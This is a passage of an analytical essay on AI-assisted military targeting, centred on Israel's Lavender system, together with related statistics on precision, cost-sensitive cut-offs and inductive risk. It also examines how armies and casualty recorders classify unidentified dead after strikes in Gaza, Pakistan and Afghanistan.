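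According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence. The 10% error rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, so it is not comparable to SKYNET's false alarm rates, which are the percentages of people who should not have been flagged but were, out of everyone who should not have been. If the 10% rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, it marked about 3,700 wrongly.

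The true number could be higher, because the sample reflected the cut-off in use at the time and a lower cut-off would normally let in more errors. The number also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but it treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman could count as a correct result under the first description and as an error under the second.

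The officers said that the only required human check on a junior target was whether he was male, because the army believed that the armed groups' military wings had no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, for example listening for a man's voice. According to B., Lavender's most common mistake occurred when a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could detect that a phone now belonged to the militant's wife, but not that it belonged to another man.

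The officers' accounts differ on how long this continued. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that a few weeks later the army began tracking everyone it had marked. These accounts are therefore not enough to calculate how many people died because of a Lavender score.

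### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In the Fortune article *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, Meyer (2024) reports that the military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the magazine could not verify what the officers said.

A statement by the Israeli military, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. According to the statement, Lavender is not a list of approved targets, and an analyst may not identify someone as a target solely because he appears in it. Under the procedure it describes, a second intelligence officer has to approve the analyst's finding, and a commander decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli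 academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly describe such tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process.

| Question | The officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | It scores people by their resemblance to known militants | It organises and cross-references intelligence |
| Could its output alone make someone a target? | Yes, for junior militants, if the person was male | No, an analyst has to examine the evidence |
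| Did anyone weigh civilian harm for each strike? | No, the army set a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Yes, the procedures require it |
| Whom did the training data include? | Civil defence workers and ministry employees, among others | Not addressed |
| How often was Lavender wrong? | In about 10% of cases | No figure |
| Did the working definition of "operative" change? | Yes, repeatedly | Not addressed |

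The two sides contradict each other on the first three questions. The military's statement neither confirms nor denies what the officers said on the other three, which concern the category itself. It legally defines a target as a member of an organised armed group or a person who directly participates in hostilities, but does not explain how analysts decide who is a member. Even the army may not know the error rate. IEMed (2025), a publication of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, lists a lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about Israel's systems.

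Part of the disagreement may arise because the statement mostly describes what the procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. An army under pressure can skip steps that its own rules require.

The descriptions of the software are harder to reconcile. The most useful evidence is footage, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His team ranked the results and set a cut-off, and he emphasised that people made the final decisions. He said the system had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He may have been talking about a system other than Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it used any such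 AI.

If the officers are right about Lavender, it is the kind of system that Yee (2025) rejects in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*. He argues that existing definitions of "terrorist" in AI lack construct validity, and that machine learning should at most help identify particular individuals already deemed terrorists. On this view, it would be acceptable to use machine learning to look for a known commander, but not to search a population for people who resemble him.

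### Whether human review corrects the category

The military's defence relies on the analyst who examines each case. How well people resist bad advice from a machine is partly an empirical question, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested it experimentally in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same tasks in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

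Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their original choice. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.

In the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer in the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the young members of the public.

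The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials and treats this as unwarranted distrust of the machine. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials roughly equal the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The experiment suggests that reviewers do not inevitably defer to a machine and that training may help, although it could not show that training caused the difference. People can also overrule a machine that is right, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. B. defended Lavender on similar grounds, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

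Conditions in Gaza would have made independent judgment harder. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. B. recalled that after officers found Lavender was usually right, they checked only the target's sex. Officers also said they had been told to treat its output much like an order. An officer who obeys that instruction is following policy, so training him to be more sceptical would do little unless the policy changed.

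Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders' standard mattered more than the length of the review.

Unlike analysts of phone records, the cadets also had the evidence they needed in the picture, and everyone agreed on what made an aircraft hostile. A reviewer in Gaza with enough time, and with information that the model had not used, could discover that a phone had changed hands or that two men shared a name, but he could not correct his superiors' definition of an operative. If they counted civil defence workers as operatives, even the most careful reviewer would confirm that a man drove a rescue truck and still leave him on the list.

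## Cut-offs, error costs and the choice of definition

An army can also make its model look more accurate by counting rescue workers as operatives. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are fighters whom soldiers may lawfully attack. A model trained to find fighters flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. It therefore flags 16,000 fighters and 19,600 other people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the category, is about 45%. As with SKYNET, even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large population.

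Now suppose the army widens its label to "operative", which includes 30,000 police officers and civil defence workers, all of them civilians in law. The retrained model is as good at its new task as it was at the old one. It flags 80% of fighters, 80% of the police and civil defence workers, and 2% of everyone else.

| | Label covers fighters only | Label also covers police and civil defence |
|---|---|---|
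| People who fit the label | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged, and fit the label | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Flagged, but do not fit the label | 19,600 | 19,000 |
| Total flagged | 35,600 | 59,000 |
| Precision the army would report | 45% | 68% |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 45% | 27% |
| Civilians flagged | 19,600 | 43,000 |

The second model finds no additional fighters and flags more than twice as many civilians, yet its reported precision is much higher. This happens because precision depends on the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the category. If b is the base rate, t the share of the category that the model flags, and f the share of everyone else that it flags, then

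precision = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

Widening the label raises b from 2% to 5% and leaves t and f unchanged. In practice, a mixed group might be harder to recognise, but even if the second model found only half of the operatives, its reported precision would still rise to 57%.

A model that predicted the wider label perfectly would flag all 50,000 operatives and nobody else, so the army could report a precision of 100%. But only 40% of the people flagged would be fighters, a lower share than among those flagged by the first model, even with its errors.

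### The cost of each error

Even with the right label, someone has to decide how likely a person must be to be a fighter before soldiers attack him. Let p be that probability, C_FP the cost of attacking a civilian (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of sparing a fighter (a false negative). An attack is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Attacking is the less costly choice when

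(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and shows that the decision depends on only one number, which in this simple case is the ratio of the two costs. Someone therefore has to decide how many spared fighters would be as bad as one attacked civilian, but doesn't have to assign an absolute value to a life. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, it is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 99%.

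The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate the ratio implied by an existing cut-off. If drone crews needed to be only 45% sure that people were not civilians, as Shoker's interviewee Kris recalled, the standard implied that killing a civilian was about four-fifths as bad as letting a fighter go.

Elkan points out that acting against the more probable answer can be rational. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably honest, because a fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer. By the same reasoning, an army could attack people who are probably civilians if it thought sparing a fighter was bad enough. The presumption of civilian status rules this out, so the law limits how much weight a commander may give to the error of sparing a fighter relative to that of attacking a civilian, though it does not set a specific ratio.

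Bystanders complicate the sum. Suppose an attack does harm worth k to other people, whoever the target turns out to be. The condition becomes

p > (C_FP + k) / (C_FP + C_FN)

If k is larger than C_FN, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and no amount of certainty about the target can justify the attack. An army must also choose what to include in k. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes research that used mobile phone data from Yemen and found that American drone strikes drove civilians from their homes even when the strikes caused no casualties. An army that counts only deaths would set k at zero for such a strike.

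Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) caution in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a single cut-off also assumes error costs are the same for everyone. Sparing a man who is about to launch a rocket is more dangerous than sparing one who is asleep. The rule also compares only two actions, although soldiers can often keep watching or try to make an arrest.

All of this requires a real probability, and a model's score may not be one. Developers often train models on samples with a much higher share of positive cases than the population has, and Elkan gives a formula to correct for this. Suppose half the people in the training sample were fighters, and the model gives a man a 90% chance of being one, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the invented territory, there are 2 fighters for every 98 other people, so the odds fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1. The man's real chance of being a fighter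 is about 16%. The correction assumes that fighters and civilians behave as they did in the training data, but war can change their behaviour.

### Errors near the cut-off

The 10% error rate that officers reported for Lavender is an average over the whole sample they checked. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why such averages can mislead. Precision is the average probability of everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it, whose cases were never in doubt, but the choice of cut-off affects only the people close to it.

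For example, a list of 10,000 people might have this make-up:

| Position on the list | People | Civilians among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |
| Middle scores | 3,000 | 420 | 14% |
| Just above the cut-off | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| **Whole list** | **10,000** | **1,000** | **10%** |

This list meets a commander's requirement of 90% certainty only on average. The two lower groups, which together contain 4,000 people, each fall below 90%, and someone just above the cut-off is nearly as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

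The average error rate also changes slowly when the cut-off moves. If the army lowers the cut-off to add another 1,000 people, half of them civilians, the error rate for the whole list rises only from 10% to just under 14%. The relevant figure for that decision is the 50% error rate among the people added.

### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Philosophers of science argued in the 1940s and 1950s about whether judgments of this kind belong to science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they do. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner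 also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked how sure they needed to be. Philosophers now call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. Suppose tests establish some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist instead report the probability and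 let the vet and the doctor each weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has already made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. He also conceded that real science is nothing like his description, since textbooks print the laws of electrodynamics without probabilities.

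Jeffrey's advice is good for choosing a cut-off. The same score might justify monitoring someone's phone but not bombing his house. If software reports only "flagged", both decisions get the same cut-off. Reporting a tested probability instead leaves the choice to the commander who has to answer for it.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objects that scientists take such risks long before they have a probability to report. Her best example is a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts who examined them in 1990 could not agree even with newly revised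 criteria, so they voted, and a published account described four votes out of seven as a "consensus".

A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and puts public health at risk, while one who classifies them all as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. The 1990 reading of the slides led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation. An official who receives only the final tumour rate does not know which slides were doubtful, so he cannot apply his own values to them.

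Douglas does not think values can count as evidence. A pathologist must not see cancer in a slide because he wants stricter rules, and she supports hiding the dose from the pathologists to prevent this. Hiding the dose would not have worked fully with these slides, since other liver damage revealed which rats had received the higher doses.

Opinion has moved in her direction. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes that the ideal of value-free science seems to have lost support among philosophers since 2000. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a competition in which machine-learning models did poorly at predicting how people's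 lives would turn out. Concluding too readily that such outcomes are unpredictable could deprive people of useful help, while the opposite mistake could waste public money on tools that do not work.

### A probability of what?

A disputed label is a harder problem for Jeffrey than a doubtful slide, because the model's probabilities can be entirely accurate. Suppose a commander in the invented territory thinks attacking a civilian is twice as bad as sparing a fighter, which gives a cut-off of 67%. His only evidence about each person is whether the model has flagged them, and he knows how often its flags are correct. With the first model, a flag means a probability of 45%, so he does not attack. With the second, it means 68%, so he attacks all 59,000 flagged people, 43,000 of whom are civilians.

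The commander has followed Jeffrey's advice and applied his own values to a correct probability. But that was the probability that someone was an "operative", and he had set his error costs for fighters. Whoever widened the label therefore reversed his decision, even though his values stayed the same.

A good answer from Jeffrey's defenders is that the model should report a separate probability for each role. It might assign a man a 3% chance of being a fighter, a 90% chance of being a civil defence worker and a 7% chance of being neither. The commander and his lawyers could then decide which roles make someone a lawful target. They would have to settle the definition openly, and another army with a narrower view of the law could use the same figures.

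This would be a large improvement, but it would not remove every value judgment from the model. Somebody still has to choose the list of roles. If the list has a single entry for "logistics", a commander who thinks he may attack ammunition drivers but not cooks cannot use the model to tell them apart. Somebody also has to label the people in the training data, including the man who joined one ambush last year and now drives an ambulance. Whoever labels him has to decide which mistake would be worse, as the pathologist does with a doubtful slide. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works well for the cut-off, but Douglas has the better argument about the label.

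### Near certainty in Pakistan

Researchers could study at least one change in the standard of proof for lethal force. In May 2013 Barack Obama announced that, outside declared war zones, the United States would carry out a drone strike only with "near certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. The policy also required near certainty about the target's identity, a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and no feasible way to capture the target. The Bush administration had required only "reasonable certainty".

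Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, estimated the effect in Pakistan using records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation that compiled media reports and official statements on each strike. Where sources disagreed on the number of deaths, the researchers used the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures. They dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech, because former officials told them that the government had introduced the standard gradually before announcing it.

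| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Combatants' share of deaths, monthly average | 69% | 95% |

The figures for deaths per strike follow from the study's totals. A simple before-and-after comparison could reflect a trend that had begun earlier, so the researchers fitted one line to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at that date. They estimated that the new standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. They also ran a simulation that gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from earlier strikes under Obama, and concluded that the policy had saved about 320 civilians.

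These estimates are uncertain. On the study's most cautious calculation, gaps this large would appear by chance 7% to 23% of the time if nothing had changed, depending on the outcome and the period. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The study also found no sudden drop at July 2011 when it analysed strikes individually instead of by month. The researchers chose that date partly by searching the same data for a break, which makes a gap there less surprising. Even the number of strikes is unclear, since the text gives 351 but the summary figures add up to 430.

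Rudner would add that the 5% convention is a choice about which errors to risk. A government that could save hundreds of lives at little cost might reasonably adopt a stricter standard even if the evidence for it were too weak for a journal to publish.

Other things changed in the same years. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, credits better drones, more analysts and linguists, and improved intelligence with helping crews hit the right targets, but says these were not enough without the near-certainty standard. The researchers acknowledge that by 2011 the United States had already killed the most dangerous militants in Pakistan, so it may have had fewer targets worth attacking. The decline in strikes cannot be the whole explanation, because civilian deaths per strike fell by about three-quarters while the number of strikes per month fell by about two-fifths.

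The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer thought the stricter rules had an effect "only at the margins". The Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* replies that critics like him date the change from the 2013 speech, when most of the improvement had already happened. But the improvement continued after the speech. According to Bureau figures reported by Bennett-Jones, 371 strikes before it killed between 416 and 953 civilians, while the next 42 killed between none and six.

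The researchers also claim that the stricter standard did not make the United States less safe, because it led to no attack on American soil from Pakistan. This is a narrow measure of the harm that sparing a fighter can cause. Many of the militants were fighting in Afghanistan, where a man spared by a drone crew could go on to kill American or Afghan soldiers. The study mentions an American general's campaign for "courageous restraint" in Afghanistan, which saved civilians but led to more American casualties. In Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*, the researchers call the number of civilian deaths that officials will accept "a politically motivated calculation", but a full calculation would also have to include military casualties.

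The fall in deaths is good evidence that the rules for approving strikes matter. But the new policy raised the cut-off and, according to Raman and colleagues, also shifted the basis for strikes from patterns of behaviour to positive identification of the target. Because the cut-off and the proxy changed together, the data cannot show which change saved more lives.

A standard of near certainty that no civilian will die is also only as strict as its definition of a civilian. If the army in the invented territory counts policemen as operatives, it can bomb a police station and still meet the standard, and it will record the dead as combatants.

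## Counting the dead: how unknown people are classified after a strike

After a strike, someone has to classify the dead, often without knowing who they were. Suppose an army kills 100 people, all of whom it attacked as fighters. Investigators confirm that 20 were fighters and 10 were civilians, but never find out which the other 70 were. The final count of fighters and civilians then depends on the default rule, which assigns a category to people about whom too little is known.

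| Treatment of the 70 unknown people | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as fighters | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Count them as civilians | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 20 | 10 | 33% |

If a model had selected these 100 people, the army could report a precision of 90% or 20% for the same strikes, depending on how it classified the unknown dead. Commanders may rely on that figure when deciding whether to keep using the model or change its cut-off, so the record of results is part of the classifier.

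The army may also use these records to retrain the model. If it counts unknown people as fighters, 70 of the 90 "fighter" labels in the training data will be guesses, and the model will learn to flag similar people. If it counts them as civilians, any fighters among the 70 will be mislabelled, and the model will learn to classify similar men as civilians. Developers could train only on the 30 identified people, but they may not be typical, because a known commander or a small child is easier to classify than a young man whom nobody recognises.

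The law requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but that rule is meant to protect the living from attack, not to count the dead. Presuming that all 70 people were civilians, or that all were combatants, will give a wrong total unless they all belonged to the same side. But an army that presumes the dead were combatants cannot find out how well it obeyed the rule when they were alive.

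### The American count of military-age males

In May 2012 the New York Times article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported that Barack Obama had accepted a CIA method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". The exception was for men whom explicit intelligence proved innocent after their deaths. According to a 2012 article on the Airwars website, the Bush administration had apparently devised the method.

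Counterterrorism officials told the Times that this was simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". One added that innocent neighbours do not hitch rides on trucks carrying guns and bombs to the border. That argument is reasonable for people riding on such trucks, but much weaker for everyone in a district where militants live.

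Drone crews used similar reasoning to select targets. If being a man near militants is both the reason for attacking someone and the reason for recording him as a militant, the record will confirm the judgment whether or not it was right. Only the deaths of women, children and old men, and of men whom someone later clears, can then appear as mistakes.

The official figures were correspondingly low. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. Another senior official put the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama in the single digits, while independent estimates were in the dozens or hundreds. Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they did not believe the number could be so low. An administration official who objected to the CIA's method said, "They count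 the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

The rule's scope is unclear. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* reports that an unnamed administration official confirmed a narrower version, in which officials assumed that several men of fighting age in a house were all involved if the United States knew that people there were making explosives or plotting an attack. This is a better inference than one based on a whole "strike zone", but officials could still count a hostage such as Giovanni Lo Porto as a militant until someone learned who he was. ProPublica could not establish whether the rule applied only to the CIA or to all covert drone strikes.

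Four years later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the government's own figures in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By its count, non-combatants made up about 2% to 5% of the dead. Non-governmental organisations had estimated 200 to 900 non-combatant deaths for the same period.

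In a footnote, ODNI denied that the government counted "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" as combatants. This denial alone rules out little, since it would be true even if the government counted nearly all of them. More importantly, ODNI said its non-combatant figures include people for whom there was an "insufficient basis" to conclude that they were combatants, which is the opposite of the default the Times had described.

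Whether it made much difference depends on what analysts accepted as a sufficient basis, which ODNI did not specify. If being in a militant's house was enough, few people's status would have remained in doubt. The review procedures had also "evolved over time", so both accounts may be accurate for different years. But the totals go back to 2009 and would reflect the later rule only if officials had reclassified the earlier deaths.

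Different definitions of a combatant probably explain part of the gap between the official and independent figures. ODNI uses the broad American test of membership in an armed group, so an organisation that follows the ICRC's guidance could agree with ODNI on every fact about a group's cook and still count him as a civilian. ODNI also argued that American agencies had intelligence that outsiders lacked, and that militants fed false reports to local media. Both claims are plausible. But ODNI published totals without listing individual strikes, so nobody outside the government can tell how much of the gap comes from better intelligence, a wider definition or a different default for unknown people.

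Official labels can also affect independent counts. The Intercept (2014) complained that, more than two years after the Times report, news media were still describing unidentified victims as "militants". Raman and colleagues' study of the near-certainty standard relied on media reports and official statements. Officials' default classification makes the study's estimate that 95% of the later dead were combatants less reliable, but if officials applied the same default throughout, it would not explain why civilian deaths fell.

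### "Enemy killed in action"

American forces in Afghanistan used a similar label. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, published in October 2015, draws on leaked military slides about Operation Haymaker, a campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the country's north-east. Each mission aimed to capture or kill one particular person, whom the military called a "jackpot" if the mission succeeded. The slides compare raids with airstrikes over five months of 2012.

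| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets captured or killed | 13 | 19 |
| People captured or killed | 63 | 155 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |
| Intended targets as a share of people captured or killed | 21% | 12% |

The military calculated its success rate by dividing jackpots by missions, so a strike that killed its target and ten other people counted as a complete success. It is unclear from the slide whether the 155 deaths include the 19 targets. If they do not, the targets' share of the deaths falls from 12% to 11%.

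The military recorded all 155 as "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. The intelligence official who leaked the slides told The Intercept that this was the default. Unless evidence showed that a dead person was not a military-age male, or was one but not an unlawful combatant, he said, "They label them EKIA." The label appears in the slides, but the explanation of the rule comes only from this unnamed source. The slides do not establish how many of the dead were civilians. A Taliban commander may well travel with armed followers, who would be lawful targets, but the label would be the same if he had been travelling with civilian relatives.

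In one case, the military counted a man as an enemy before confirming who he was. In October 2012 it requested permission to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, and rated its confidence between nine and ten on a scale of one to ten. A few days later, a drone killed a man whom analysts had matched to Munib's intercepted communications. The strike report recorded one enemy killed, with confirmation that he was Munib still "pending". Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. The announcement may have been a cover story for the drone strike. If it was true, the drone had killed someone else, and the military had already counted him as an enemy.

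Misidentifications are easier to correct after a raid than after an airstrike. Raids killed only two of the 63 people in the table, and interrogators could question the 61 prisoners and release anyone captured by mistake. After an airstrike, correction depends on someone continuing to investigate a man already recorded as an enemy.

### Two Israeli counts of dead militants

Israel's military has used two methods that give very different totals. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025 with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a classified military intelligence database that lists 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the journalists' sources, the names come from documents captured from the groups, which the journalists could not verify.

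In May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. A source said that analysts had attached a specific piece of intelligence to every death they considered certain. The journalists saw the totals but not the names or the intelligence.

Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, without separating civilians from militants. The journalists subtracted the militants in the database from this total and treated everyone else as a civilian:

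(53,000 − 8,900) / 53,000 ≈ 83%

If only the certain deaths are counted as militant deaths, the result is 86%. Both calculations assume that the ministry's total includes all the dead militants in the database.

This is the reverse of the default the Times reported in 2012. The subtraction counts as civilians any fighters whose bodies nobody identified or whose names were never on the list. The intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the true number of dead militants was probably higher. The database also omits Gazans who fought without joining either group, some of whom would still be civilians under the ICRC's guidance.

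The "at least" in the headline is therefore too strong. +972 Magazine argues that the civilian share could be higher, because studies suggest the ministry has missed many deaths, possibly tens of thousands. If 20,000 more people had died and all were civilians, the share would be 88%. But the missing dead may include fighters, and the database cannot show how many.

The army's earlier method produced much higher counts of militants killed. In late 2024 its Southern Command estimated that it had killed about 17,000, without a list of names. An official security source said that such figures relied largely on officers' testimony, such as a commander's report of killing five terrorists. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", and that one brigade's reports implied it had killed twice as many Hamas operatives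 as there were in its area.

+972 Magazine reports that a battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. It also cites a finding by the newspaper Haaretz that the army could verify only 10 of 200 reported "terrorists" as Hamas operatives. In both cases, soldiers recorded a status they had not established. This doesn't prove that all the unarmed or unverified people were civilians, since a fighter may be unarmed when he dies and an unverified person may still be a fighter.

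The army's published total of dead militants also fell, from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 two months later, although a cumulative count should never fall. Itzhak Brik, a retired general who used to handle soldiers' complaints, blamed a culture that measured success by the number killed. The commander of Unit 8200 had circulated a daily graph of dead operatives, which his subordinates called the "war dashboard". A commander judged by such a graph has a reason to classify unknown people as militants.

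| Number of militants killed | Source of the number | Civilian share of 53,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | Southern Command, late 2024, no names | 68% |
| 20,000 | Army chief's speech, January 2025 | 62% |

The last two rows combine older estimates with the May 2025 death toll, so they somewhat overstate the civilian share those estimates implied at the time. Even so, the choice of method changes the result by about 20 percentage points.

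The named count is the better evidence of how many militants the army could identify among the dead. It roughly agrees with a figure of 6,500 that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials gave a Palestinian analyst in December 2024, although that figure includes political members and the groups had their own reasons to adjust it. An Israeli spokesman claimed in December 2023 that two civilians had been killed for every militant. For that ratio to be true in May 2025, the database would have to be missing about 8,800 dead militants, nearly as many as it contained. For the one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later claimed, it would have to be missing about 17,600.

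The military confirmed that the database exists but gave two different responses to the figures. It first described the count as a complex process that combined many intelligence sources, and did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer, called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It offered no other total and did not immediately explain why its answer had changed.

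### How independent recorders handle doubt

Organisations that document deaths in war face the same problem, usually with less access to intelligence. Every Casualty Counts' *Dealing with ambiguity when publishing or releasing information* describes four common solutions. (Every Casualty Counts coordinates an international network of casualty recorders.) Recorders may:

- assign the best-supported status and state how uncertain it is
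- hold the case back until they have more evidence
- put the person in an "unknown status" category
- include the person in the total without assigning a status

Holding cases back means the published share describes only people whose status was easy to establish, as in the third row of the opening table. The other methods keep each death in the count and show readers that its classification is in doubt.

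When sources disagree about a victim, some recorders publish a range. Others follow the majority of sources, trust certain kinds of source more, or discuss the case as a team, according to Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*. Following the majority is risky if five newspapers all repeat one official's statement that the dead were militants. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) warns about such "circular reporting" in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019).

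Local knowledge can help recorders classify the dead. Some are suspicious of a claim that victims belonged to an armed group if the victims' community protests or petitions the authorities, since communities don't normally do this when members of armed groups die. They are also wary when an armed group claims a dead man as a member without describing his role, because the group may want to count him as a martyr, just as an army may want to count him as a dead enemy.

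Careful recorders can reach different totals from the same facts. Every Casualty Counts' *Developing combat status definitions* mentions one recorder who counted off-duty soldiers as civilians and another who counted members of armed groups as civilians if they were living their normal lives when they died. A third refused to count foreign contractors as civilians, even if they had no combat role, because they had chosen to risk their lives for money. An "unknown" category cannot resolve these differences, because the recorders disagree about how to classify people whose circumstances are known.

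OHCHR requires casualty recorders to define their terms, explain whether "civilian" is a factual description or a legal finding, and disclose any presumption they use. For example, a recorder may presume that people killed in the bombing of a market were civilians unless there is information to the contrary. This presumption is a default rule, but because it is disclosed, readers can recalculate the total without it.

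Official statistics now use the same approach. For the UN's indicator of conflict deaths, OHCHR's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) provides separate series for civilians, non-civilians and people of unknown status. NATO and UN peacekeeping handbooks refer to the *Standards for Casualty Recording*, a set of 58 that recorders agreed in 2016. However, Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording* acknowledges that the standards cannot be imposed on any government.

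### What an "unknown" column reveals

If a count lists c civilians and u unknown people among n dead, the civilian share must lie between

c / n and (c + u) / n

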